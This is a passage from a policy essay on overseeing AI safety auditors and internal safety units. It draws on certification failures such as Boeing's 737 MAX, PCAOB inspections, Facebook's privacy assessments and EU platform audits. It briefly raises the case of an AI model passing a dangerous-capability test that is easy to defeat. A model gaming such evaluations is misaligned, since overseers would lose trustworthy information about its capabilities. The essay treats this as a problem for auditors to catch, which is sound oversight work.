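An AI certifier could easily fail in this way. Its auditors might record that they interviewed the head of the safety unit, sampled 60 release decisions and confirmed that the developer had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. This could all be true even if the test was so easy to defeat that the model would have passed regardless of its capabilities. To find out, someone has to rerun the test or at least read it closely.

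### Re-inspection, lawsuits and lost licences

The most direct remedy is to send a second team to repeat a random share of audits, as the Gujarat researchers did with their back-checks. If a certifier writes ten lenient reports and an overseer repeats one audit in five at random, the chance of repeating at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. With only two lenient reports, the chance is 36 per cent. There are few frontier developers today, so each certifier would write few reports and the overseer should repeat a larger share.

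A repeat audit has to be able to find what the first one missed. PIP's staff hid the gel whenever they heard that auditors were coming, so another announced audit would probably have failed as well. If the Brumadinho dam was already unstable at the time of the government inspection that TÜV SÜD cites, the second inspector missed it. In AI, the second team would need a preserved copy of the model and the records as they stood during the first audit. Otherwise the certifier could blame any difference in findings on later changes.

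Civil liability costs the public less, because victims and their lawyers do the investigating. It also compensates people, which re-inspection does not. But it works slowly. More than eighteen years passed between TÜV Rheinland's audit in November 2004 and the ruling that settled that it had breached its duty. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a certifier that expects to pay €100 million in eighteen and a half years need only set aside about €40 million today, and the people who signed its report may have retired long before it pays.

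The reasoning in the French rulings could also encourage auditors to examine less. TÜV Rheinland was liable largely because its auditors had looked at the purchasing department and missed the warning signs there. A cautious lawyer might conclude that an auditor who opens fewer records will find fewer such signs, and so have fewer duties to investigate. Courts and regulators can prevent this by setting a minimum that every auditor must examine, as the EU did when it made sample testing compulsory.

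In AI, the threat of a claim as large as the one in Munich might also deter a small non-profit from reviewing frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues propose targeted legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, on condition that they follow established best practice. The condition matters because a general immunity would also remove the threat for careless auditors.

Withdrawing a certifier's licence is quicker than a lawsuit and deters large firms as well as small ones. A Brazilian court barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country, but only after the Brumadinho dam, which it had certified as stable, collapsed. An overseer can use this power in time only if it learns of bad work before an accident reveals it. It may also hesitate when there are few certifiers, because closing one leaves its clients without a replacement. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, the world's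 largest companies had only four big audit firms to choose from, which made it hard to accept losing another. Suspending individual auditors, or stopping a firm from taking new clients, would be easier.

Re-inspection should get most of the money because re-inspectors can find a bad audit before anyone is hurt. The other two remedies give certifiers a reason to worry about what the re-inspectors find.

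### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would give final approval to its standards to make them legitimate, but the body would be outside government so that it could keep up with the industry.

The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities, which would suit such a specialised field better than a single licence. However, Brundage and colleagues propose that the AI evaluation community set up the programme, so the people who wrote the criteria would often be judging their friends, their rivals or themselves.

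Their third proposal could start without a new law. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for independent studies of how many audits take place and how good they are, and the results would be public. If those studies only count reports and grade their clarity, they will repeat the weakness of accreditation. They would be far more useful if the researchers could reopen some audits and test the conclusions. Developers would have to agree to that access. Money from AI companies would also need to go into a common pool, for the same reasons that audit fees would.

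All three proposals need people who can judge technical AI safety work, and there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work in outside safety assessment, which may be enough for the total workload. If ten developers each had one review a year, each review occupied ten people for four months, and an overseer repeated one in five, the work would take 40 person-years annually. But the team repeating a review cannot include anyone who worked on the first one, and it should not include people who hold shares in the developer or hope to work there. For a narrow subject such as biological weapons, these exclusions could leave very few candidates.

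Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract to specialists, and that they automate procedures and make them reproducible where they can. Reproducible procedures would especially help an overseer, because a second team could rerun a test without having to design it. The overseer would still need someone who could recognise a badly designed test. Brundage and colleagues also call for rapid growth in the number of auditors without a loss of quality, but training auditors takes years, and AI developers can hire away the best.

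## Which review results are published

Publishing audits would help an overseer that can repeat only a few of them, because customers, journalists and academics could read the rest. Companies and reviewers often resist this, arguing that staff speak less freely when their words may appear in a newspaper and that a detailed list of weaknesses would help competitors and attackers. Industries differ widely in what they publish. The public never sees the ratings of American nuclear plants, while Facebook has to publish its auditors' conclusions every year.

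### Nuclear plants: ratings the public never sees

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The utilities fund INPO and their executives sit on its board. A council of 9 to 15 advisers, mainly from outside the industry, meets periodically to give the board a wider view, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

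The utilities had a selfish reason to want strict inspections. According to the NRC, they recognised that one utility's actions affect all the others. Another accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and federal law requires reactor owners to share the cost when the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes experienced operators from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and compare what they see with INPO's written objectives. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and sends the report to the utility's chief executive. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, describes a closed annual meeting at which chief executives also learn how their peers' plants did. NRC staff may read the reports but generally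 do not keep copies, because those could become public records.

A low rating can also cost a utility money, even though its customers never see the rating. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and is scathing about the NRC, writes that insuring a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible.

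INPO's defenders say that secrecy encourages candour, because a plant manager can admit a mistake without giving evidence to a plaintiff's lawyer, and an inspector can write a blunt report without alarming the public. A federal appeals court considered this argument after a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, demanded the NRC's copies of INPO reports on safety incidents. INPO had supplied them voluntarily, on condition that the NRC kept them confidential. In 1992 the court ruled that the government may withhold voluntarily supplied commercial information if the supplier does not normally make it public. The judges were concerned that companies might stop volunteering such information if they could not trust the government to keep it confidential.

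Nobody has compared the secrecy with a period of publication, so it is hard to say how much it increases candour. The NRC's public records contain some early INPO evaluations, listed in NRC (2020), including a 52-page one from 1982 on the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. INPO still exists, and in 2026 it and the NRC published a joint account of American nuclear safety, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026). But releasing a few old reports is a weak test of what would happen if INPO published every new one. Secrecy also protects the company better than it protects employees, who may fear the chief executive who receives the report more than they fear newspapers.

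The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how little a confidential rating can do when executives ignore it. According to Rees, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left. People living near the plant did not know about INPO's earlier warnings, so they could not press the company to act on them.

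AI developers would find this arrangement harder to set up than the utilities did. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so an operator from Georgia could help a plant in Ohio without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, so a peer reviewer would return to their own company knowing a rival's secrets. Developers also don't share liability the way reactor owners do, though a disaster at one could well bring strict regulation on all of them.

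### Audit firms: a year to correct faults

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, promptly publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids it to disclose criticisms of a firm's quality control for at least 12 months after it first publishes the inspection report (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Publishes Extra Guidance on Remediation Process*, 2024). If the firm corrects the problems to the board's satisfaction within that time, the criticisms stay secret. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them, as it did on 1 September 2026 when it released additional parts of two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

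An audit firm's quality control is very similar to an AI developer's safety programme. It consists of the people, policies and checks that the firm uses to make sure its audits are sound, and it is part of a business that earns money by completing those audits. A partner who wants to sign off a client's accounts can put pressure on the colleagues who check the work, just as a product manager who wants to release a model can.

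The grace period gives a firm a reason to cooperate, since it can keep a fault private by fixing it. This only works if publication would harm the firm. In a 2014 article, *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, Albert Nagy found that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published their uncorrected faults, so clients apparently read the reports or hear about them. However, a firm that ignores its regulator for a year may also be losing clients for other reasons, and a loss of market share is not evidence that audits improved. The four largest audit firms may also have less to fear from publication, because their biggest clients have few alternatives.

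The procedure can take much longer than a year. The PCAOB issued an inspection report on Deloitte in May 2008 and did not publish its criticisms of the firm's quality control until October 2011. About eleven major AI models would have come out in that time at the rate Gomez and colleagues cite, which is one every 110 days. A deadline of a few months or the developer's next major release, whichever comes first, would make more sense for a safety unit.

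In 2026 the PCAOB kept the publication rule but relaxed its demands on quality control. It dropped a requirement from its new standard, QC 1000, that the largest firms give an outsider a role in overseeing quality control. The requirement was in the version adopted in 2024, and the standard takes effect on 15 December. According to Thomson Reuters, one critic of the change, Mahoney, wrote that the board had greatly overstated the cost by basing it on figures such as directors' pay at the biggest American companies. Responding to some of the criticism at the meeting that adopted the change, the board's chairman, Logothetis, said that some supporters of the role seemed much more certain than the board had been in 2024 that an outsider would protect audit quality from commercial pressure. The PCAOB also reduced the time firms must keep quality-control records from seven years to five. These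 amendments need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The findings that the PCAOB does publish have become hard to interpret. The four largest firms had far fewer faulty audits in the 2025 inspections than in 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds against an improvement this large happening by chance at 14,000 to one. The firms may have done better audits, or the inspectors may have become less demanding, and the results would look the same either way. A regulator that publishes grades should therefore also publish any change in how it inspects. Still, people outside the PCAOB could raise the question only because it published the results.

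### Facebook's privacy programme: a report with gaps

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside firm to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years. The firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law.

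By then the public knew about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had acquired, through a personality-quiz app, the personal data of as many as 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. Facebook had learned of the problem in December 2015, during the period PwC was assessing. It is unclear from the redacted copy whether Facebook told PwC.

PwC's task was to examine the privacy programme as Facebook had defined it. A reply to the FTC, which EPIC also obtained, describes that programme as nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls. Even if all 61 worked as written, Facebook may not have designed them to stop a leak like the Cambridge Analytica one. If PwC had also asked for a list of known privacy incidents and traced each to the control that should have prevented it, Facebook would have had to disclose that leak or conceal it from PwC.

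The FTC also had doubts about the assessments, but the public learned of them only after the scandal. Emails that EPIC released in October 2018 show that FTC staff thought PwC's 2015 report failed to establish how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme, and that they had similar concerns about the 2017 report. According to the reply, the controls covered acquired companies' technology once Facebook had built it into its own products. PwC intended the 2017 assessment only for Facebook's management and the FTC (PwC, 2018), so outsiders could not ask about acquisitions or any other issue before the scandal.

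In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order, which requires the assessor to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on management's statements. The next assessor, Protiviti, was much more critical. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that Protiviti found "substantial" shortfalls in the privacy programme, but that the public copy omitted the explanation. The redactions in the 230-page report even covered a count of documents.

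The regulator, the FTC, could read the full text, and in 2023 it cited the gaps the assessor had found when it proposed tighter restrictions on the company. Users could not act on the findings because they did not know whether the gaps concerned messages, photographs or an internal filing system. Facebook may have had good reasons for some of the redactions, since a description of a weak control can help someone exploit it. But unless the reason for a redaction is given, readers cannot tell whether it was made for security or to avoid embarrassment.

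### Online platforms: audits that anyone can read

The EU's Digital Services Act requires much more disclosure. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet each of their duties under the act, such as explaining why they removed a post or assessing the risks their service poses to society. They must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, according to the European Commission, though they may redact confidential or sensitive passages. They must also publish their response to the auditor's recommendations.

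Nineteen platforms published their first reports in late 2024, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) compares the results. Wikipedia met all 77 requirements that applied to it. Booking.com met only 33 of 80. Its auditor, Deloitte, found 17 failures and could not reach a conclusion on the other 30. Auditors also found material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' own transparency reports, which suggests that unaudited companies' reports deserve even less trust.

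The overall opinion is almost useless as a grade, because under the rules one failed requirement is enough to make it negative. A platform with 75 requirements and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each one would have about a 1 per cent chance (0.94^75) of avoiding a negative opinion. Even with a 1 per cent chance of failing each, it would get a negative opinion more often than not. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 platforms received negative overall opinions in 2025, although only 6 per cent of individual conclusions were negative. A reader must read the individual conclusions to learn whether a platform broke one minor rule or a dozen important ones.

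Compact, a magazine from the audit firm KPMG, also reports that negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the first two rounds, and takes this as a sign of better compliance. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it is not a neutral observer. The platforms may well have improved, but the percentage would also have fallen if auditors had become more lenient.

X, formerly Twitter, is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, found in 2024 that it had failed nine requirements, and was the only auditor in that round to issue negative conclusions on a platform's management of risks to society. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* that X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks and then hired a different auditor, BDO. The European Commission was investigating X at the time, and BDO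 belonged to an industry group that advised auditors in many cases not to judge matters under investigation.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) left out ten requirements, including those on which FTI had been most critical, explaining that the Commission might hold evidence that BDO had not seen. BDO gave X a "negative" overall opinion because of these gaps, and said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". By "negative", BDO meant that it did not know whether X had met the ten requirements, but most readers would think X had failed something. BDO also listed the ten requirements in a table as "not applicable", which could suggest that X had no duty to meet them.

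Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for auditors to skip requirements that are under investigation. He notes that auditors did not claim that the platforms had refused to cooperate, and that the act lets a company redact sensitive findings but does not excuse the auditor from making them. Auditors do worry that they could be sued if a regulator later disagreed with them. But regulators usually investigate where they suspect a problem, so the public gets no audit opinion where it most needs one. The practice continued in the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that KPMG gave no opinion on how TikTok protected minors, and that Deloitte excluded seven risks at Shein, a Chinese online shop.

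Some auditors still reach unwelcome conclusions. AliExpress, the only other platform to change auditors after the first round, went from KPMG to FTI. In 2026 AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but FTI concluded that it had not shown its measures against illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods to be effective enough. So changing auditors doesn't always lead to a more lenient audit. FTI also found, for the second year running, that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. But strict auditors aren't always right. In 2024 FTI passed X on its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X of breaching that duty.

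Holznagel also criticises the standards against which auditors judged the platforms. When Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook, it mostly copied the text of the law as its criteria and used Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. EY had agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give legal interpretations. Facebook counted 72 hours as "timely" for handling complaints, and seven violations in a year as "frequently" posting illegal content. EY did not object to any of Facebook's definitions in its report.

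These are serious faults, but outsiders found them within about a year by reading what the platforms had published. Albert could see that X had replaced a critical auditor, and Holznagel could compare EY's wording with KPMG's. PwC's assessments of Facebook had similar weaknesses, but for years almost nobody outside the company and the FTC could examine those assessments.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

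The best-known evidence that published grades make people safer comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores then rose and that restaurants' revenue depended more on their hygiene. The higher scores could have reflected more generous inspectors, but Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that displaying the grades had reduced admissions for food-related illness by about 20 per cent.

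Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed this in their 2019 paper, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards. A return to normal after an outbreak looks like an improvement. If an area usually has 1,000 cases a year and an outbreak raises this to 1,250, the number will fall by 20 per cent once the outbreak ends, whatever restaurants do.

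Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to other counties in Southern California, none of which had changed its grading. The method found the same fall in illness there, which should not have happened if the cards had caused the fall in Los Angeles. This is strong evidence against the 20 per cent estimate, though it does not prove that the cards had no effect or settle whether diners paid attention to them. Even so, supporters of published AI safety grades should no longer cite Los Angeles as proof that such grades prevent harm.

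A similar study of AI would be even harder. Jin and Leslie had thousands of restaurants and a steady number of illnesses, and still appear to have mistaken the end of an outbreak for the effect of a policy. There are only a few frontier developers, and the disasters that worry people most have not happened. The case for publishing reviews of these developers therefore depends less on measured harm than on whether outsiders can use the reports to catch weak reviews and put pressure on careless developers.

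### What a published summary must state

Few customers will read an 86-page audit report like the one BDO wrote on X. A one- or two-page summary would be enough for most of them if it covered the points in the table.

| Item | What the reviewer should state | An example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models, services and dates covered, and any important omission, such as models that only staff use | The FTC could not tell from PwC's reports how Facebook had dealt with acquisitions |
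| Criteria | Each requirement in words precise enough for a company to fail, who wrote it, and any change since the last review | EY used Facebook's own definitions of vague legal terms |
| Access refused | Each record, system or interview that the reviewer asked for and did not get, with the reason | X told FTI that it had assessed certain data risks separately but did not produce the assessment |
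| Assurance level | Whether assurance is limited or reasonable, what the reviewer tested and what it only read about, and which requirements it did not judge | BDO's "negative" opinion on X meant that it had not judged ten requirements |
| Unresolved findings | The number and seriousness of open faults, when the reviewer found them, and the deadline for correcting them | Criticisms of Deloitte's quality control stayed secret for more than three years |
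| Redactions | How much text is missing, who removed it and why, and whether it would change a reader's view of the result | The public learned that Facebook's privacy programme had "substantial" shortfalls but not what they were |

Reviewers need to take the most care when publishing unresolved findings. The PCAOB publishes the details of a fault because the audit firm has failed to correct it, and a weakness in a firm's training programme is not much use to a criminal. Publishing an AI developer's uncorrected fault in the same detail might teach people how to get past a safeguard that was still in use. The summary could instead report, for example, one major fault in the monitoring of the live service, found on 3 March and due for correction by 1 June. If the developer missed the deadline, the reviewer would announce it. Customers could then decide whether to keep using the product, and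 attackers would learn very little about the fault.

The reviewer should write the summary, because a company that writes its own can quote the one favourable sentence in a critical report. The company must still be able to request redactions, since it knows best which details are dangerous or commercially sensitive. The overseer should receive both the full report and the public version, and have the power to restore any passage the company removed only to avoid embarrassment.

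## Safety units inside a commercial product line

A reviewer can publish only the faults that somebody found and wrote down, and the people best placed to find them usually work for the company that wants to sell the product. Their managers can often get something unsafe approved without ordering it, by leaving the unit short of staff, setting a deadline it cannot meet, or promoting a more agreeable colleague. Boeing is the best-documented case, because its employees certify its aircraft on behalf of the American regulator and several investigations have examined how the company treated them.

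### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA has delegated parts of this work to manufacturers' engineers for more than 50 years because they know the aircraft better than FAA staff do. Under the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer chooses employees to form an ODA unit. These employees test parts, check designs against the regulations and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer still pays and supervises them.

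Before the FAA created ODA in 2005, it appointed these engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency. ODA placed the company's own managers between the engineers and the agency, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching FAA specialists, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check no longer existed.

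The FAA also had few people to supervise the unit. The unit had about 1,500 Boeing employees, and the FAA office overseeing it had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The agency meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and keep the rest. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, but by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that when the FAA did check ODA units, it often recorded minor matters such as paperwork errors.

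### What the unit knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. A false sensor reading set it off repeatedly in both crashes, which killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes four occasions when members of Boeing's unit knew something important and did not tell the FAA.

Boeing feared that presenting MCAS as new would have "a greater certification and training impact", so it planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A unit member approved this plan in 2013. In 2016 another member questioned how repeated activation would affect pilots, after a test pilot had struggled with it. Boeing concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement and made only minor adjustments. Several members knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had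 taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had considered the result catastrophic. In 2017 a member knew that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the new aircraft, although the approved design required it.

No rule specifically required the unit to pass such concerns on. An assessor who compared its work with its procedures might therefore have found nothing wrong, and the FAA's draft review after the first crash concluded that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with regulations. A safety unit needs a written duty to report serious concerns to someone outside the company. A reviewer should look for both broken rules and concerns that the company settled internally.

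These four look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time, and the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. But an international panel of aviation authorities also thought that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had fully understood MCAS. The FAA was also at fault, because staff in one of its offices knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 and did not tell colleagues in other offices.

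### How managers put pressure on a unit

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed members of its unit about undue pressure from managers. Of the 523 who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had encountered it more than once. Some 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee sometimes writes that the 39 per cent "experienced" pressure, which is a stronger claim than the survey's wording supports.

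When Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey in 2019, he replied that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report pressure. But people can understand a procedure and still be afraid to use it. Congress got the survey from a whistleblower. A reviewer should run its own anonymous survey instead of waiting for the company's.

Respondents blamed heavy workloads, among other things, and a company can create heavy workloads without cutting anyone's budget. If a safety unit keeps 20 staff while the number of releases doubles, each release gets half as much attention. A reviewer should therefore compare the unit's budget with the number of releases it had to assess each year.

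The reporting line matters because the person who sets an employee's daily priorities usually also judges the employee's work. FAA (2020) alleged that employees in two of Boeing's ODA units reported, between November 2017 and July 2019, to managers who did not hold approved ODA posts. An organisation chart prepared for a certifier might well have shown only the approved posts. Appraisal records are better evidence because they name the person who assessed each employee.

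Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) also reports an allegation that, after a unit manager reported undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that "highly qualified manager" for a better job. One such decision can silence every colleague who hears about it. A reviewer could compare the pay, bonuses and promotions of staff who opposed a release with those of staff who did not. In a team of 20, averages would mean little, so reading the individual files would be more useful. Bonuses and shares tied to product launches also deserve attention, because they make a delay costly to the people who may have to recommend it.

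Schedule pressure can do similar damage. The FAA alleged that managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory harassed unit members to make them inspect faster. In mid-2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, recommended that Boeing pause the production line, but the company kept production at the same rate. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash. In an AI company, a reviewer could compare the planned and actual length of each safety test with the date when the sales team first promised the product. If tests planned for six weeks repeatedly end after two, just before a launch, someone is probably cutting them short to meet the launch date.

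Managers can also control what the unit sees and who hears its conclusions. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, it did not update the affected certification plans, and the FAA office supervising the unit learned of the redesign only after the first crash. A reviewer could test for this by picking several concerns from staff messages or test logs and tracing each one to the report that reached the board. If the company kept earlier drafts of the report, the reviewer could also see what someone had removed.

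The most direct way to weaken a safety unit is to replace staff who object, which Boeing managers threatened to do, according to the FAA. A reviewer could ask for a list of everyone who left the unit or changed jobs, compare the dates with known disputes, and interview some of the people who left. A reorganisation can have the same effect without dismissals, for example by moving safety specialists into the product teams whose work they used to judge. If an executive overruled the unit, the reviewer should check whether the executive gave reasons at the time.

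Signs of pressure do not prove that the unit gave in. In both cases the FAA brought in 2020, it found that unit members had still made sure aircraft were safe before certifying them. A reviewer should record the pressure anyway, because the next employee may give in to it.

### Fines, a new law and four missing bolts

Boeing responded that undue pressure was inconsistent with its values, and that it had investigated the allegations and disclosed them to the FAA. It paid $1.21 million to settle both cases (FAA, 2021), and another $5.4 million for failing to meet its obligations under a 2015 settlement. That settlement had already cost it $12 million and barred the two heads of its ODA programme from advocating for the company. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or roughly $12 million every five hours.

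In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to protect the unit. The act made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with unit members, and required the FAA to approve each new member. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain critical findings until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people would react, which had been badly wrong for MCAS. The FAA expected the act to allow larger fines for undue pressure.

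The act also set up a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. The experts found that Boeing had reorganised its unit and improved the reporting line, which left fewer openings for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's staff through pay and through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first.

Seven weeks before that report, on 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft had taken off without four essential bolts, according to Aviación al Día (2025), and the FAA then limited production to 38 aircraft a month.

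The FAA itself had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft since 2019, so the failure cannot be blamed on delegating that task to Boeing. An inspector who did not work for Boeing had approved this aircraft. The inspector's independence did not help, because cabin panelling hid the missing bolts and Boeing's workers had not recorded opening the door plug for a repair.

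Pressure on the unit had also continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (FAA, 2025). The agency found hundreds of breaches of the quality system. It also found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had already determined did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing said it was reviewing the penalty and pointed to the safety and quality plan it had introduced in 2024 under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025).

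In the same month, the FAA began to return authority to Boeing. The unit and the FAA's inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks for the 737 MAX and for the 787, another model on which Boeing had lost this authority in 2022. After eight months of "comparable production quality findings", the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all these certificates from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The FAA had already renewed the unit's wider authority for three years in May 2025.

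This trial was sensible and a clear improvement on 2023. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, the inspector general found that FAA officials had tried to restore Boeing's authority over the 787 that year based on only three inspections. But Boeing's unit knew that its authority depended on the outcome of the new trial, so it had a strong reason to be strict. The FAA also gave no figures in its announcement. Boeing's unit and the FAA's inspectors were both certifying finished aircraft, so they could have missed the same hidden fault. The FAA will continue to inspect the production line, where an inspector is more likely to notice missing bolts.

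### Units that the law keeps apart from production

European and American rules offer two other designs. The EU's is in Decision 768/2008/EC, a template for the Union's product laws. Under Article R21, a manufacturer may use an accredited in-house body instead of an outside one for certain product checks. The in-house body must be a separate and identifiable part of the company, may work only for that company, and may not take part in designing, making, supplying, installing, using or maintaining the products it assesses. It must also show the national accreditation body that its reporting arrangements keep it impartial.

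Under EU law, in-house bodies may take part in procedures in which the manufacturer controls its own production and a second body tests aspects of the product. They cannot replace a notified body where the law requires one to examine a design or approve a quality system, as it did for PIP's breast implants.

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, makes similar distinctions. In its 2012 edition, a Type A body is independent of everyone who makes, sells or uses what it inspects. A Type B body is a separate part of a company and inspects only for that company, much like an EU in-house body. A Type C body may be involved in designing or making the products it inspects and may inspect for others, as long as it keeps these responsibilities sufficiently separate.

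Boeing's unit would have had trouble qualifying as Type B, because its members could also serve as the company's technical experts. Respondents to the 2016 survey named this dual role as a possible source of pressure. An AI safety unit would have the same difficulty if the people who built a filter also tested it.

American drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products. The unit reviews the production records of every batch before release, and a production manager who urgently needs a batch cannot ship it without the unit's approval. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules is legally adulterated even if a laboratory finds nothing wrong with it. The Food and Drug Administration can therefore act without proving that the drug was harmful.

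The members of the quality unit are still company employees, and the rule has not prevented every fraud. The American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty in 2013 to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the regulator. Rejecting a batch of drugs is also much easier than rejecting an AI model, because the manufacturer has set the tests and limits in advance and can make another batch. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so rejecting one affects much of its annual output.

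### What separation costs

Separation can cut a safety unit off from the people who know most about the product. View from the Wing defends delegation on these grounds, citing roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The history of MCAS partly supports this argument. Members of Boeing's unit knew about the simulator test and the test pilot's difficulties because they worked inside the company. If they had worked at a separate firm and received only the final documents, they might never have heard of either.

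AI developers could lose even more from a separate safety unit, because their methods change every few months and researchers often discuss a problem long before anyone writes it down. A tester who did not see how colleagues trained a model may not know which weaknesses to look for. Good researchers may also avoid a separate unit if they expect to fall behind in their field.

Some ways of separating safety staff from the product line, however, barely reduce what they know about the product. A committee of independent directors can decide safety staff's pay, promotion and dismissal while they still sit with the engineers and attend their meetings. The company can let them read all of a product's code but not write any of it. It can also let them raise concerns directly with an outside body, whereas Boeing's procedures made it hard for unit members to go directly to the FAA.

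Familiarity between safety staff and engineers would remain a problem, as it is between resident examiners and the banks they supervise. A second group that does not work with the engineers could make the final decision, but it would know only what the first group told it. Protecting safety staff's pay and jobs is a better first step. It would remove the opportunities for retaliation that an expert panel still found at Boeing in 2024, and safety staff could keep attending the engineers' meetings.

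### The certificate as sales material

Once customers ask about AI safety, the sales department also wants a certificate, which creates a second conflict. The product line gains most by getting a certificate that covers very little, since that is cheap to obtain, and advertising it as if it covered a lot.

A developer that had only its cloud service certified could put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website, the same words it would use if the auditors had examined everything. Careful customers would ask for the scope statement, but many others would see only the certification logo.

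ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers, is meant to prevent this. A certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. If the certifier narrows the scope, the company must change its advertising. But the certifier has to enforce these rules against a paying client, whose advertisements also promote the certifier.

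A safety judgement can become a selling point even without a certificate. Boeing wanted airlines to need little extra pilot training for the 737 MAX. The House committee reports that the company left out synthetic airspeed, a safety technology, because of its cost and because it might have jeopardised the limited training requirements. Boeing also described MCAS as an addition to an old system because it feared a "training impact". As with a narrow scope statement, Boeing gained by making MCAS look smaller to reviewers than it was.

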